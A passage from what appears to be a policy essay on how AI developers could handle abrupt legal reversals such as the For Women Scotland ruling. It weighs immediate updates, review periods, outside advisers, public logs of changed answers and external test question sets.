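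### Procedures for a reversal

No major developer appears to have published a procedure specifically for abrupt reversals. Parts of one exist.

| Procedure | Main benefit | Main risk | Does it exist? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate update | The model stops giving old law | It spreads an early misreading of the ruling | Yes, through web search and changes to standing instructions |
| Review period | The developer has time to learn what the ruling requires | Users get old law if the delay covers legal answers | Only for rules: OpenAI reviews changes to the Model Spec, but has announced no waiting period for answers |
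| Outside advice | People without the developer's interests examine the change | The developer can ignore them or choose friendly ones | Partly: OpenAI consults the public and experts but makes the decision itself |
| Public log of changed answers | Outsiders can check the reasons | The developer may log only harmless changes | No: OpenAI logs revisions to its rules, not to its models' answers |
| Separate treatment of law and morals | A ruling does not settle a moral question by accident | Some questions mix the two | Partly: the Model Spec treats factual and moral questions differently, without a rule for reversals |

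An assistant should update immediately on the court's holding. A secretary who asked on 17 April 2025 needed the law as the court had declared it the day before, and no panel of advisers could have improved on the judgment. The assistant should also present the regulator's interpretation at once and attribute it to the regulator.

On moral questions, a delay does users very little harm, since a neutral answer given the day before a ruling is nearly always still a good one the day after. A developer could promise not to change how its assistant handles the moral question for three months after a ruling, except to correct errors. For *For Women Scotland*, that period would have lasted until mid-July 2025, by which time the equality commission had already reworded its first guidance. After that, the developer could change its approach, but it would have to give a reason other than the ruling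 itself.

Outside advisers would be most useful at that later stage. The developer should appoint them before it knows what the next reversal will be about, for fixed terms that outlast an election, and should publish all their advice, including any it rejects. The Oversight Board is a rough model, since Meta pays for it through a trust the company does not control, and Meta has to follow the board's decisions on individual posts. Giving advisers that much power over a model's answers would invite the objection that nobody elected them, so publishing their advice seems a better start than making it binding.

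The log would do most to expose a conflict of interest. An entry could be short:

> Before 16 April 2025, the assistant followed the regulator in saying that a gender recognition certificate changes a person's sex under the Equality Act. It now says that a certificate does not, because of the Supreme Court's judgment that day. The new answer applies in England, Wales and Scotland. The assistant's answers about fairness have not changed, and no government or campaign group requested a change.

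Nobody could log every answer, because a model words its replies differently each time and users ask about so many things. The developer could instead have the model tested after every update on a fixed list of, say, 500 questions chosen by people outside the company. At the 5% threshold, about 25 answers would seem to have changed by chance alone, so testers would have to ask those questions again before logging any change. They should also keep some of the questions secret so that the developer can't train the model on them.

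A log could attract pressure as well as expose it, since an official could use it to find answers that had not yet changed. The White House punished AP for a policy that AP had explained publicly. But a developer with a written procedure can at least show that it followed the same steps after an earlier ruling that the official liked.

These procedures also stop working once a model leaves its developer's control. Anyone can download an open-weight model, retrain it to call a ruling just or unjust, and use it to run a club help desk. The developer will not know, and its log will still list the old answer. The secretary would then have to rely on whoever runs the help desk, which may be the governing body that changed its policy.
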